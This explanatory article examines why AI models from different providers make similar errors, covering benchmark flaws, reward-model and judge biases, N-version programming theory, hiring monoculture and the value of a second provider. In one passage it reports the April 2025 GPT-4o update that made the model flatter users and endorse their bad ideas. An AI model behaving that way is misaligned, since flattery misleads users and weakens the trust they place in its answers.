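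The second reason was that many tasks were unfair. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve reliably, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests reject any fix that does not match an unstated detail. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, although the task never mentions that name. Every model that passes must use that name, so passing solutions look alike for a reason that has little to do with good programming.

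Flawed tests also make models fail the same tasks, as wrong answer keys do in multiple-choice benchmarks. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Suppose two models fail all 82, and each also fails 18 of the other 418 tasks independently. Both score 80%, and they fail together on about 83 tasks, compared with 20 if all their failures were independent. Their error consistency is 0.78, even though they share no weakness in programming. The real effect is smaller, because models pass some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, in at least one case with the help of remembered release notes.

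OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The rapid rise could reflect developers concentrating on whatever benchmark the industry adopts, or a general improvement in coding ability. Scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither audit compares how similar the models' programs are.

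### What raters and automated judges reward

Developers also share a target when the people or programs that rate their models' answers favor similar answers. Length is the best-known example. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which language models used as judges preferred longer answers more strongly than people did. Reward models, which score answers for use in training, have the same tendency. If several developers use such scores in training, all of their models will drift towards longer answers.

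*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested other features by comparing how often reward models, automated judges and people preferred answers edited to show them. The automated raters preferred jargon and vague statements considerably more than people did. Their preference for structured answers, such as those with headings and lists, was closer to people's, and they favored agreeable answers about as much as people did. Training on automated scores would therefore reproduce the human preference for structure and agreement and exaggerate the preference for jargon. All four reward models were trained on one public data collection that many other open reward models also use, so some developers share the same training target as well as having similar raters.

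In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Any provider that rewarded its model for user approval in the same way could see a similar change. But the episode also shows that users' quick ratings can differ from their considered opinions, and that a provider may correct the model when that happens.

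A preference for familiar answers would matter most for open-ended questions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which human raters favored answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. A reward model that learned those ratings perfectly would also learn this bias. Automated judges appear to share it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes evidence that they prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. It also finds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge. Those preferences may therefore come from pretraining, where different providers' models have the most data in common.

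The formula shows how a mild preference of this kind acts. Suppose the reward is λ × ln p₀(y), so that answers the starting model finds more likely earn more. The result is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + λ/β)

If two models each compare time to a river 50% of the time, to a thief 30% and to a weaver 20%, their answers match 38% of the time. If λ equals β, training squares the probabilities and rescales them to 66%, 24% and 11%, and the models match 50% of the time. If λ is three times β, the river's share rises to 87% and the match rate to 76%. This happens even if no rater likes rivers in particular, as long as raters prefer answers that are already common.

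This effect adds to that of supervised fine-tuning, and the checkpoint studies found that most of the movement towards common answers happens at that earlier stage. But fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that it could leave models less varied or more varied than the data they were meant to match, depending on the model and dataset.

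### Whether raters favor the commonest answer

Jiang and colleagues took 50 open-ended requests with 15 answers each and collected 25 human ratings per answer. They compared the average human rating with automated scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judges. The automated scores followed the human ratings less closely when people liked the answers about equally, and also when people disagreed with each other. The researchers argue that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, so a model trained on those scores overvalues one of them. In the tree example, rewarding oak and maple equally leaves the models matching 46% of the time, while rewarding oak alone raises that to 92%.

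Some of the drop is a statistical effect. When all the answers in a group have nearly the same human rating, there is little variation left to predict, so even a good judge's scores will correlate less with the ratings. Disagreement between raters also lowers the correlation, because it makes their average rating noisier.

Parikh cites the study as evidence that judges and reward models prefer the most common answers, but its comparison measures how well automated scores match human ratings, not which answers score highest. Each reward model could overvalue a different answer, which would make the models trained on them less alike. The work on familiar and predictable text does support a bias toward common answers.

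Automated raters have different preferences, so developers that use different raters are not optimizing for exactly the same thing. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four raters and found that one, Skywork, lacked the usual preference for long answers, and that the raters gave quite different weight to unique content.

### Style and skills more than shared mistakes

A shared target should affect style more than particular facts. Every training example adjusts the length, tone and layout of a model's answers, but a question about an obscure chemical compound may never appear in training. When it does, the reward usually favors the right answer, which moves models trained on it away from any mistake they shared. Two developers that aim at the same benchmarks should therefore produce models with similar strengths, a similar style and more agreement on right answers.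 The shared target gives no reason to expect the models to choose the same wrong answer on questions that training did not cover.

The exception is a reward that is itself wrong. If an answer key has an error, or raters believe a popular misconception, training favors the mistake in every model trained on that reward. In the tree example, training would still favor oak if oak were the wrong answer. A shared target could explain some shared errors on questions about common misconceptions, but it does not explain well why the Google and Writer models gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question they both missed.

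Shared benchmarks also don't explain some of the strongest agreement on open-ended questions. In Parikh's census, oak dominates the answers when models are asked to name a tree, though no well-known leaderboard rewards that answer. People's general preference for familiar answers may contribute, but the base models already favored most of the common answers before any training that rewarded them.

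Models also disagree on some tasks that leaderboards do not influence. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) asked nine open-weight models to generate people's preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model was consistent with itself, but the models agreed little even on the most likely choices, and changing the model altered the results more than rewording the prompt did. This fits the prediction that models are less alike on tasks that public rankings ignore, but the tree question is just as far from any ranking, so the absence of a leaderboard cannot explain why the two results differ. A simpler explanation is that English writing has a standard example of a tree but no standard airline preference.

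None of these studies isolates the effect of a benchmark on similarity. Singh and colleagues came close with their fine-tuning experiment, but they used a single base model and measured how often it won. Researchers could adapt the two-developer experiment suggested for post-training by fine-tuning one copy of each base model on Arena data and another on the same amount of some other common dataset. They could then check which dataset made the models' answers to unrelated prompts more alike.

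Researchers can use existing records to test whether public benchmarks make models more alike. The large studies of shared errors all used public benchmarks, which developers can study and which may have leaked into training data. If these benchmarks contribute to the similarity, models should share more errors on them than on newly written private questions of equal difficulty.

### When providers gain by being different

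Providers also want to stand out, and how much a shared target makes their models alike depends on how they are rewarded. Suppose 60% of users prefer answers with headings and lists, and 40% prefer plain paragraphs. On a leaderboard that compares models head to head, a model that uses headings and lists beats a plain one 60% of the time and ties with others like itself. A provider that switches to plain paragraphs always lowers its score, however many competitors it has.

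In a market, the result can be the opposite. If three providers all use headings and split the users equally, each has a third of them. If one provider switches to plain paragraphs, it gets the 40% of users who prefer them. With only two providers, switching would cut its share from 50% to 40%. This example is simplified, since users also choose models for price, ability and habit, but it suggests that a single public ranking encourages imitation more than ordinary competition does.

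Six models in Parikh's census, adapted for role-play or by community developers, seem to be intended for a different audience. Their answers were less conventional, with an average surprisal of 2.50 bits, compared with 1.54 for models from leading American developers. Much of the difference disappeared when Parikh asked for the least random output. One of the six, WizardLM-2, had given widely varied answers, but its most likely answer was usually the same as the other models'. Its surprisal fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, making it the most conventional model in that test.

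Differences between the leading providers' models are sometimes more stable. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight answers, while most models said cheddar. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released on the same day, scored from 1.60 to 1.99 bits. The census does not show whether any company intended these differences. Parikh suspects that developers do not track this kind of sameness when they prepare a release. If so, competition would be unlikely to reduce it.

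## Theory: how much protection a second provider can give

If competition does little to keep models different, customers need to know how much a second provider with a similar model protects them. Engineers faced the same question decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. One proposal was N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the system accepts the majority's answer. The full benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why versions usually don't fail independently.

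### Why separately trained models fail together

Some inputs are harder than others. Let q(x) be the probability that a model drawn at random from all those that developers might have trained fails on input x. If a customer draws two models separately, their failures on that one input are independent, so both fail with probability q(x) × q(x). Averaging over all the inputs that the customer sends gives

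P(both fail) = average of q(x)²

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = (average of q)² + variance of q

If failures were independent, the probability that both models fail would be only the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Models trained entirely separately can therefore still fail together, because one model's failure is a sign that the input is hard.

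Suppose each model fails half the time on the hardest 10% of inputs and never on the rest, so it fails on 5% of inputs overall. If failures were independent across all inputs, two models would both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 2.5% of all inputs, which is ten times as many. The extra 2.25 percentage points are the variance of q, the probability that a model fails on a given input.

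Adding a third model and taking a majority vote does not help in this example. At least two of the three models fail on half of the hard inputs, so the vote is wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single model. If each model failed on 60% of the hard inputs, the majority would fail on about 65% of them, so voting would be worse than using one model. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting does no worse on average than a single model if no input causes more than half of the models to fail.

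Programs can fail together far more often than independence would predict, even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on about two inputs in 10,000, where no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that level takes seventeen programs.

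The variance also connects this theory to error consistency, the measure of whether two models fail on the same questions. For two models with the same failure rate p, the formulas combine to give

P(both fail) = p² + error consistency × p × (1 − p)

If two models each fail on 5% of inputs and their error consistency is 0.47, a customer can expect both to fail on about 2.5% of inputs.

### When two methods have different hard inputs

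Eckhardt and Lee assume that both models come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If providers A and B use different methods, each has its own probabilities of failure, q_A(x) and q_B(x), and

P(both fail) = average of q_A × average of q_B + covariance of q_A and q_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the table, each provider's models fail half the time on the tenth of inputs that are hard for them and never on the rest.

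| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Inputs on which both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 2.5% |
| Half | 1.25% |
| One tenth | 0.25%, the independent figure |
| None | 0% |

With no overlap, the two models never fail together, which is better than independence.

Two models trained by different methods fail together no more often than the average of two pairs that each use a single method, but they can fail together more often than a pair from the better method. Suppose B's models always fail on a fifth of the inputs, including all of A's hard tenth. A model from A and a model from B then fail together on 5% of inputs, while two separately trained models from A fail together on 2.5%.

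*Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) points out that these formulas describe the average over randomly drawn pairs. A customer buys one particular pair, which may do better or worse than average, and has to test it. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses requires about 4,600 tests without a failure. To be equally confident that two models fail together less than once in 1,000 uses, the customer would need to test them on about 4,600 typical inputs without a joint failure.

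### Twenty-seven programs written separately

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

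Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, and eight versions failed together on two inputs.

Even so, a second version would have helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average pair failed together on about 13 of the million inputs. That is about 36 times as many as expected if versions failed independently, but about 54 times fewer than a single version failed on. When one version failed, another was right about 98% of the time.

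About half of the faults occurred in more than one version, and these shared faults involved students from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding errors then gave wrong results in borderline cases. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed the faults to gaps in the students' mathematics rather than to the specification.

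Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment, saying that the programs were small, the student programmers had followed no strict development process and 200 tests were too few. In their own later experiment, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose researchers included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.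 The reply is convincing on the statistics, but it leaves open how large the correlation between failures would be with professional programmers or larger systems. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Agents from five vendors wrote 69 versions from the original specification, and 21 of them failed the acceptance test. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the two sets of results.

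| Versions | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The number of joint failures is nearly the same in all three languages, which suggests that the same few hundred inputs caused them each time. But some agents came from the same vendor, so the result does not show how often models from different providers fail together. All the agents worked from the same specification, and a misleading sentence in it could have affected every one.

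### Models that share training data

Eckhardt and Lee take the difficulty of each input as given. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how much developers can reduce joint failure if all their models learn from the same dataset. Their theory assumes that every input has one correct yes-or-no answer and that the training examples are a random sample with correct labels. It also requires each model to be accurate on its own.

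q(x) is the probability that one training run produces a model that is wrong about x. It depends on which examples the dataset happens to contain and on random choices during training, such as the starting weights. If developers trained k models on k separate datasets, all of them would be wrong about x with probability q(x)^k.

A shared dataset can create a blind spot that training more models on it will not remove. Suppose 1% of loan applicants belong to a group that banks can recognize as reliable only if they have seen examples of it. A dataset of 100 past applicants has a 37% chance of containing none of them. In that case, every bank that trains on it may reject the whole group, and applicants from that group would gain nothing by trying another of these banks. The chance falls to 0.7% with 500 past applicants and 0.004% with 1,000. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case,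 only more data can reduce such joint failures.

Training again on the same data does help when the errors come from random choices in training. Cohen and colleagues proved this for methods that usually give the same answer about x when the dataset changes but the random choices do not. Let ρ be an upper limit on the probability that the answer changes. If q(x) is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

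P(all k models are wrong about x) ≤ (2q(x) + √ρ)^k

If q(x) is 5% and ρ is 1%, the limit is 4% for two models, 0.8% for three and 0.03% for five, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Consistency across datasets leads to variety between models because an error that hardly depends on the dataset must depend on the random choices, which differ from one model to the next. Nobody has shown that commercial training has this consistency, and Cohen and colleagues say that giving each model its own data is usually more efficient than achieving it.

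Two assistants can be more likely to fail together if they share a base model. Suppose that, for some input, half of all possible base models lead to assistants that never fail and the other half lead to assistants that fail 20% of the time. The average failure rate is 10%, so two assistants built on separately trained base models would both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they share a base model, the probability is half of 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. Fine-tuning a base model again usually can't remove a blind spot it already has.

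Language models break the theory's assumptions in ways that probably make joint failure more common. Web text contains popular mistakes, which two models can both learn. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory would need to be extended to cover wrong labels, because shared label noise can cause joint failure. Even with separate datasets, failures would not be independent across a workload. The joint failure rate would be the average of q(x)², which exceeds the rate expected if failures were independent whenever some inputs are harder than others.

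### Failures of service and failures of judgement

A provider can fail in service, by giving no answer or none on acceptable terms, or in judgement, by giving a wrong answer. Similarity between models weakens a second provider's protection only against failures of judgement.

| What goes wrong | What a second provider offers |
|---|---|
| One provider has an outage. | An alternative, however similar the models are |
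| One provider raises its price. | An alternative, however similar the models are |
| One provider withdraws a model. | An alternative, however similar the models are |
| One model is wrong and the other is right. | A warning, if the customer compares the answers |
| Both models are wrong in different ways. | A warning, but no correct answer |
| Both models give the same wrong answer. | Nothing, and the agreement may give false confidence |

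Similarity between two models even helps when one provider's service fails, because prompts written for one model are more likely to work on the other. A model that can easily replace another therefore tends to be poor at catching the other's errors.

The second provider must still be a separate service. Suppose each provider is unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are unrelated, both are down together 0.01% of the time. If half of each provider's downtime comes from a data center that both use, they are down together at least 0.5% of the time. A reseller of the first provider's model would offer even less protection.

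For failures of judgement, the benefit depends on how the customer uses the second model. A customer who switches only during outages gets no protection, because a wrong answer does not trigger the switch. Suppose the customer compares every answer from two models that share the same hard tenth of inputs, and that the models give the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint failures, as the average pair did on Helm. Wrong answers then get through on 1.5% of inputs, compared with 5% for one model alone. The models disagree on another 6%, which someone has to check. If the models failed independently and chose at random among three wrong options, wrong answers would get through on only about 0.08% of inputs.

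Both models also receive the same prompt, so an ambiguous or mistaken instruction can mislead both. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing had a related concern when it decided against diverse software for its 777. Developing separate versions would have limited communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340.

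Customers can also seek variety without a second provider. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a slightly different input to any of the 27 student programs that failed. The chance of another failure ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault. Rewording a question for the same model is a similar tactic, and its benefit probably varies as widely. Aircraft designers use instruments that measure the same thing by different physical principles. A customer could likewise check a model's answer with a calculator, a database or a person, because the inputs that are hard for them are more likely to differ from those that are hard for the model.

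### How each cause of similarity affects joint failure

The causes of similarity between models change q(x) in different ways. Shared web text raises it for every provider on inputs where the web lacks the answer or repeats a mistake, and leaves it low elsewhere, which increases the variance. Similar architectures could do the same if a common design makes certain inputs hard. Faulty or misleading questions also raise q(x), but they cause errors in people too, so changing providers or training data cannot fix them.

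Shared post-training can increase joint failure even if it leaves average accuracy unchanged. Suppose 40% of models fail on each input in one half of the inputs, and 60% fail on each input in the other half. Two models then fail together on 26% of inputs, barely more than the 25% expected if their failures were independent. If post-training makes every model give the answer that most models already favored, no model fails on the easier half and every model fails on the harder half. Each model still fails on 50% of inputs, but the two models now always fail together. Convergence through growth would have a similar effect, since chance differences between training runs would matter less and q(x) would move towards 0 or 1.

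Shared benchmarks can make failures less frequent but more dependent. Suppose 5% of models initially fail on each input, so that two models fail together on 0.25% of inputs, as independence predicts. Developers then eliminate failures on the 90% of inputs that resemble the benchmarks. Each model now fails on 0.5% of inputs, and two fail together on 0.025%. Joint failure is now ten times as common as independence predicts, but ten times rarer than before. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyzes a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but can make the programs less diverse. A benchmark with wrong answers would instead reduce accuracy by raising q(x) on the affected questions.

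Distillation mainly links the errors of particular pairs of models. Suppose a student copies its teacher's answers on a fifth of inputs, chosen without regard to difficulty, and on the rest the two fail together as often as any other pair. If each model fails on 5% of inputs and ordinary pairs fail together on 2.5%, this pair fails together on 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 3%. If many developers distill the same teacher, its mistakes spread through the whole population, and q(x) rises wherever that teacher is wrong. Replacing one of those providers with another would then add little protection.

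## Simulations and trials: several providers used together

A customer who knew which inputs each model is likely to get wrong could use formulas for joint failure to estimate what a second provider could add. Researchers have also tested combinations of models more directly, by having them grade each other's answers, screen the same job applicants and train on each other's labels.

### One model judging another

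Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and many pick a judge from a different provider so that it cannot favor its own writing. Goel and colleagues tested whether that precaution is enough. They took 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without answer options and gave each one to 39 models in two forms, multiple-choice and open-ended. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each judge. Nine judges from four developers then marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without an answer key.

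The models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice form (51% versus 41%).

Strong judges also tend to resemble accurate models, which deserve higher marks. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations between marks and similarity, which remove the effect of accuracy from both. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and two of Google's Gemma models, so similarity accounts for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy leaves unexplained. The figures include judges grading their own relatives, so the bias between unrelated providers may be smaller. The researchers also caution that they haven't shown causation, because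 nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

They compare the effect to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge can overrate a similar model without preferring anything, simply by holding the same false belief. Kim and colleagues isolated this mechanism. Their judges answered each benchmark question themselves, and another model's answer counted as correct if it matched the judge's. The judge's error in rating a model is then

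judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share that only the judge gets wrong

Suppose a judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own, and the judge misses 100 of 1,000 questions. A weaker model gets 600 right, including 20 of those 100, and gives the judge's wrong answer on another 60. The judge credits it with 580 + 60 = 640 correct answers, so it looks four percentage points better than it is. A stronger model gets 960 right, including 70 that the judge misses, and gives the judge's wrong answer on 20. The judge credits it with 890 + 20 = 910, so it looks five points worse than it is.

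Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones. If errors were independent, the judge in the example would underrate the weaker model too, at about 55% instead of 60%, so the overrating suggests shared errors. Some of it probably comes from faulty answer keys. They advise anyone using a model as a judge to check it against known answers for each model it grades.

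The same regressions imply that, on Helm, a typical model from another company would repeat about 34% of the first model's wrong answers and so fail to catch them. The figure is about 45% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. The more accurate pair is still safer because each model makes only about half as many errors, so the two give the same wrong answer on about 6.5% of all questions, compared with 9.8% for the average pair.

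### Twenty firms screening the same applicants

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using the résumé ratings described earlier. Sixty applicants and 30 job descriptions came from three fields: general IT, web development, and consulting or finance. The researchers compared five ways for firms to rank applicants:

- Every firm uses the same model.
- Each firm uses a random model from the same company.
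- Each firm uses one of the newest models from five companies.
- Each firm uses a random model from the full set of 20.
- Each firm ranks applicants at random, without a model.

In the first test, all firms had the same job to fill, and each interviewed the top quarter of its ranked list. The test measured the share of applicants whom no firm interviewed. If firms rank applicants at random, that share is 0.75 raised to the power of the number of firms, or about 0.3% with 20 firms. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If every firm uses the same model, the share is 75% regardless of the number of firms. Exclusion was slightly higher than in the random mix when firms used only one company's models or only the newest models, but it was still much closer to the random mix than to a single shared model.

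Every firm may be right to reject the same applicant, because some applicants are unsuited to the job. Suppose only the 20 applicants from the job's field are suitable, and each of 20 firms independently picks its 15 interviewees from among them. Nearly every suitable applicant will get an interview somewhere, and the other 40 will get none. The exclusion rate is 67%, far above the simulated 20%, yet no firm has made an error. Random ranking is also a poor null baseline, because it describes firms that know nothing about their applicants. A better test would count only applicants whom people rate as a good fit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their exclusion rate ignores fit.

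*Monoculture or Multiplicity* reaches a milder conclusion from a wider test of 50 models, four prompt versions and six prediction tasks. It reports that the models are similar, but that few people are rejected by all of them. The two findings are compatible, because the share of people rejected everywhere depends heavily on how selective each decision-maker is. If 20 independent decision-makers each accepted half of all applicants, all 20 would reject about one applicant in a million.

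The study also found that rewording the prompt made even a single model's predictions more varied. Kim and colleagues saw less benefit from this in hiring, where ratings from two different prompts were strongly correlated.

### What theory predicted about hiring

Economists and computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can make decisions worse overall even when the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

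For example, suppose only one of three candidates is outstanding. A recruiter identifies that person half the time and otherwise ranks the three at random. The algorithm identifies that person 70% of the time.

| First firm uses | Second firm uses | First firm hires the outstanding candidate | Second firm hires the outstanding candidate | Either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 46% | 46% | 92% |
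| Algorithm | Recruiter | 54% | 41% | 95% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 45% | 45% | 90% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if both had used recruiters. If the algorithm overlooks the outstanding candidate, both firms miss that person, whereas a second recruiter might have noticed. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm leaves both firms worse off in this way. The proof assumes that a ranking's first choice is usually better than its second, even when another ranking puts someone else first, and that a firm hiring second does better when the first firm ranks less accurately.

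*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the analysis to many firms and applicants. Each firm estimates every applicant's value with some error and makes offers to everyone above a cutoff. Applicants accept the offer they like best. If the firms' estimates are independent, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff to get a job. As the number of firms grows, the best of an applicant's scores becomes a reliable indicator of their true value, provided that very large errors are rare enough. Almost all the jobs then go to the strongest applicants, even if each firm judges poorly.

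When firms share the same estimate of each applicant, some strong applicants are rejected everywhere and some weak ones are accepted everywhere. Anyone accepted everywhere can take their favorite job, so applicants who are hired do better on average than they would if firms made independent estimates. Sending out more applications helps less, because every firm makes the same decision.

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in markets with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, averaging over 1,500 simulations. For the first prediction, they used a smaller, hand-rated set of 30 applicants and 15 firms.

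| Prediction | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Firms that share an algorithm hire weaker applicants. | Among the markets that used models, one shared model gave firms the worst hires. |
| Applicants who are hired get jobs they prefer when firms share an algorithm. | Applicants got their most preferred jobs with one shared model and their least preferred with random rankings. |
| Sending more applications helps less when firms share an algorithm. | Applicants who sent 30 applications instead of one were about twice as likely to be hired with one shared model, and about seven times as likely with random rankings. |

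The results matched the direction of all three predictions, but variety did not make up for weaker models. Firms hired best when they used the newest models, which made more similar errors than a random mix but were individually more accurate. The benefit to applicants depended on how their preferences were set. When Llama 3.1 405B chose the preferences instead of a random draw, applicants competed for the same jobs and got worse matches on average.

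Each of these markets has a fixed number of jobs, so sharing a model changes which applicants are left out but not how many. With 30 jobs for 60 applicants, half go without one whichever models the firms use. This is why the market results seem to contradict the exclusion test, in which a shared model shut out the most people.

Hedden and Raghavan (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026) conclude that many objections to a shared algorithm fail, including the claim that it raises the risk of being rejected everywhere. They accept that several algorithms provide more information than one, as long as the shared algorithm is no better than each of the others. The simulated firms with the newest models show why that condition matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much total welfare could fall in one kind of hiring market where firms receive advice.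 It finds no grave risk there but leaves other models of the problem open.

Aggregate results can hide harm to particular groups. Peng and Garg note that their model does not cover biases that a shared algorithm would spread to every employer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports such biases in data from the hiring vendor pymetrics, where 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one position whose selection method passed Black applicants at a markedly lower rate (adverse impact). Because the data come from one vendor, they do not show whether a second vendor's models would have treated the same applicants better.

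### Learning from a different model

Differences between models can be useful when one trains on another's labels. Goel and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalization, in which a larger model learns a task from a smaller model's answers and ends up better than its teacher. They did 180 training runs, pairing each of four teachers (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 language tasks. The teachers had already trained on the tasks, so they started out more accurate than the students.

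| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned what only the teacher knew | 89.2% |

Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects how far the student's accuracy lagged behind the teacher's, and controlling for that gap reduced the correlation to −0.35. The remaining effect is modest, and the runs reuse the same seven models and 15 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 180 separate experiments would.

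To see what students learned, the researchers looked at test questions that the teacher got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. Students trained on the teacher's labels answered 42% of these correctly, which suggests that they learned something from the teacher that the other student had not learned from correct labels. Some of these questions may be borderline, however, and the student trained on correct labels might have got them right in another training run.

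The last two rows of the table also show that learning everything only the teacher knew would have added just 2.9 percentage points. That figure is an average for small models on ordinary language tasks, and a teacher of comparable ability from a rival provider might know more that the student does not.

### Estimating what a second provider adds

A hiring market and a training experiment can suggest what to expect, but the benefit of using several providers depends on the customer's own task. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026), an explainer for organizations running several AI agents together, advises treating agreement between agents as something to test. It also suggests being suspicious when agents agree unanimously on an ambiguous or unfamiliar case.

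The customer can begin with a set of checked questions drawn from its own work, as described earlier. Suppose the first provider's model misses 80 of 1,000. On those 80, the second provider's model gives the right answer on 40, a different wrong answer on 10 and the same wrong answer on 30. It also gets 50 questions wrong that the first model answered correctly. If a person reviews every disagreement, the customer pays for 100 reviews and catches 50 errors. The saving is

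saving = errors caught × cost of an error − disagreements × cost of a review − price of the second model

If an error costs $40, a review costs $5 and the second model's answers cost $20 in total, the saving is $2,000 − $500 − $20 = $1,480, assuming that reviewers always find the right answer.

A fair test compares the second provider with a cheaper check, such as another model from the first provider. Suppose that model would catch 35 errors with 70 disagreements at the same price. It would save $1,030, so the second provider would save $450 more. If the figures for the two were equal, the second provider would help only with outages and other service failures.

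Catching 50 of 80 errors is a rate of 62.5%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be between 52% and 73%. The other 30 errors go unnoticed in daily use, but the customer can find some by reviewing a random sample of the answers on which the models agree. In this example, the models agree on 900 answers and 30 are wrong, so a sample of 90 would contain about three errors.

### Which differences predicted fewer shared errors

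Before paying for such a test, a customer has to choose which providers to include, and public information about the models gives some guidance. On the leaderboards, a difference in company or architecture lowered two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 8 percentage points, and some of the architecture effect probably comes from related models, which usually share a design. In the résumé ratings, Kim and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of company from chance. On Hugging Face, each standard deviation of difference in size lowered agreement by about 2 points, but developers do not publish the size of most commercial models.

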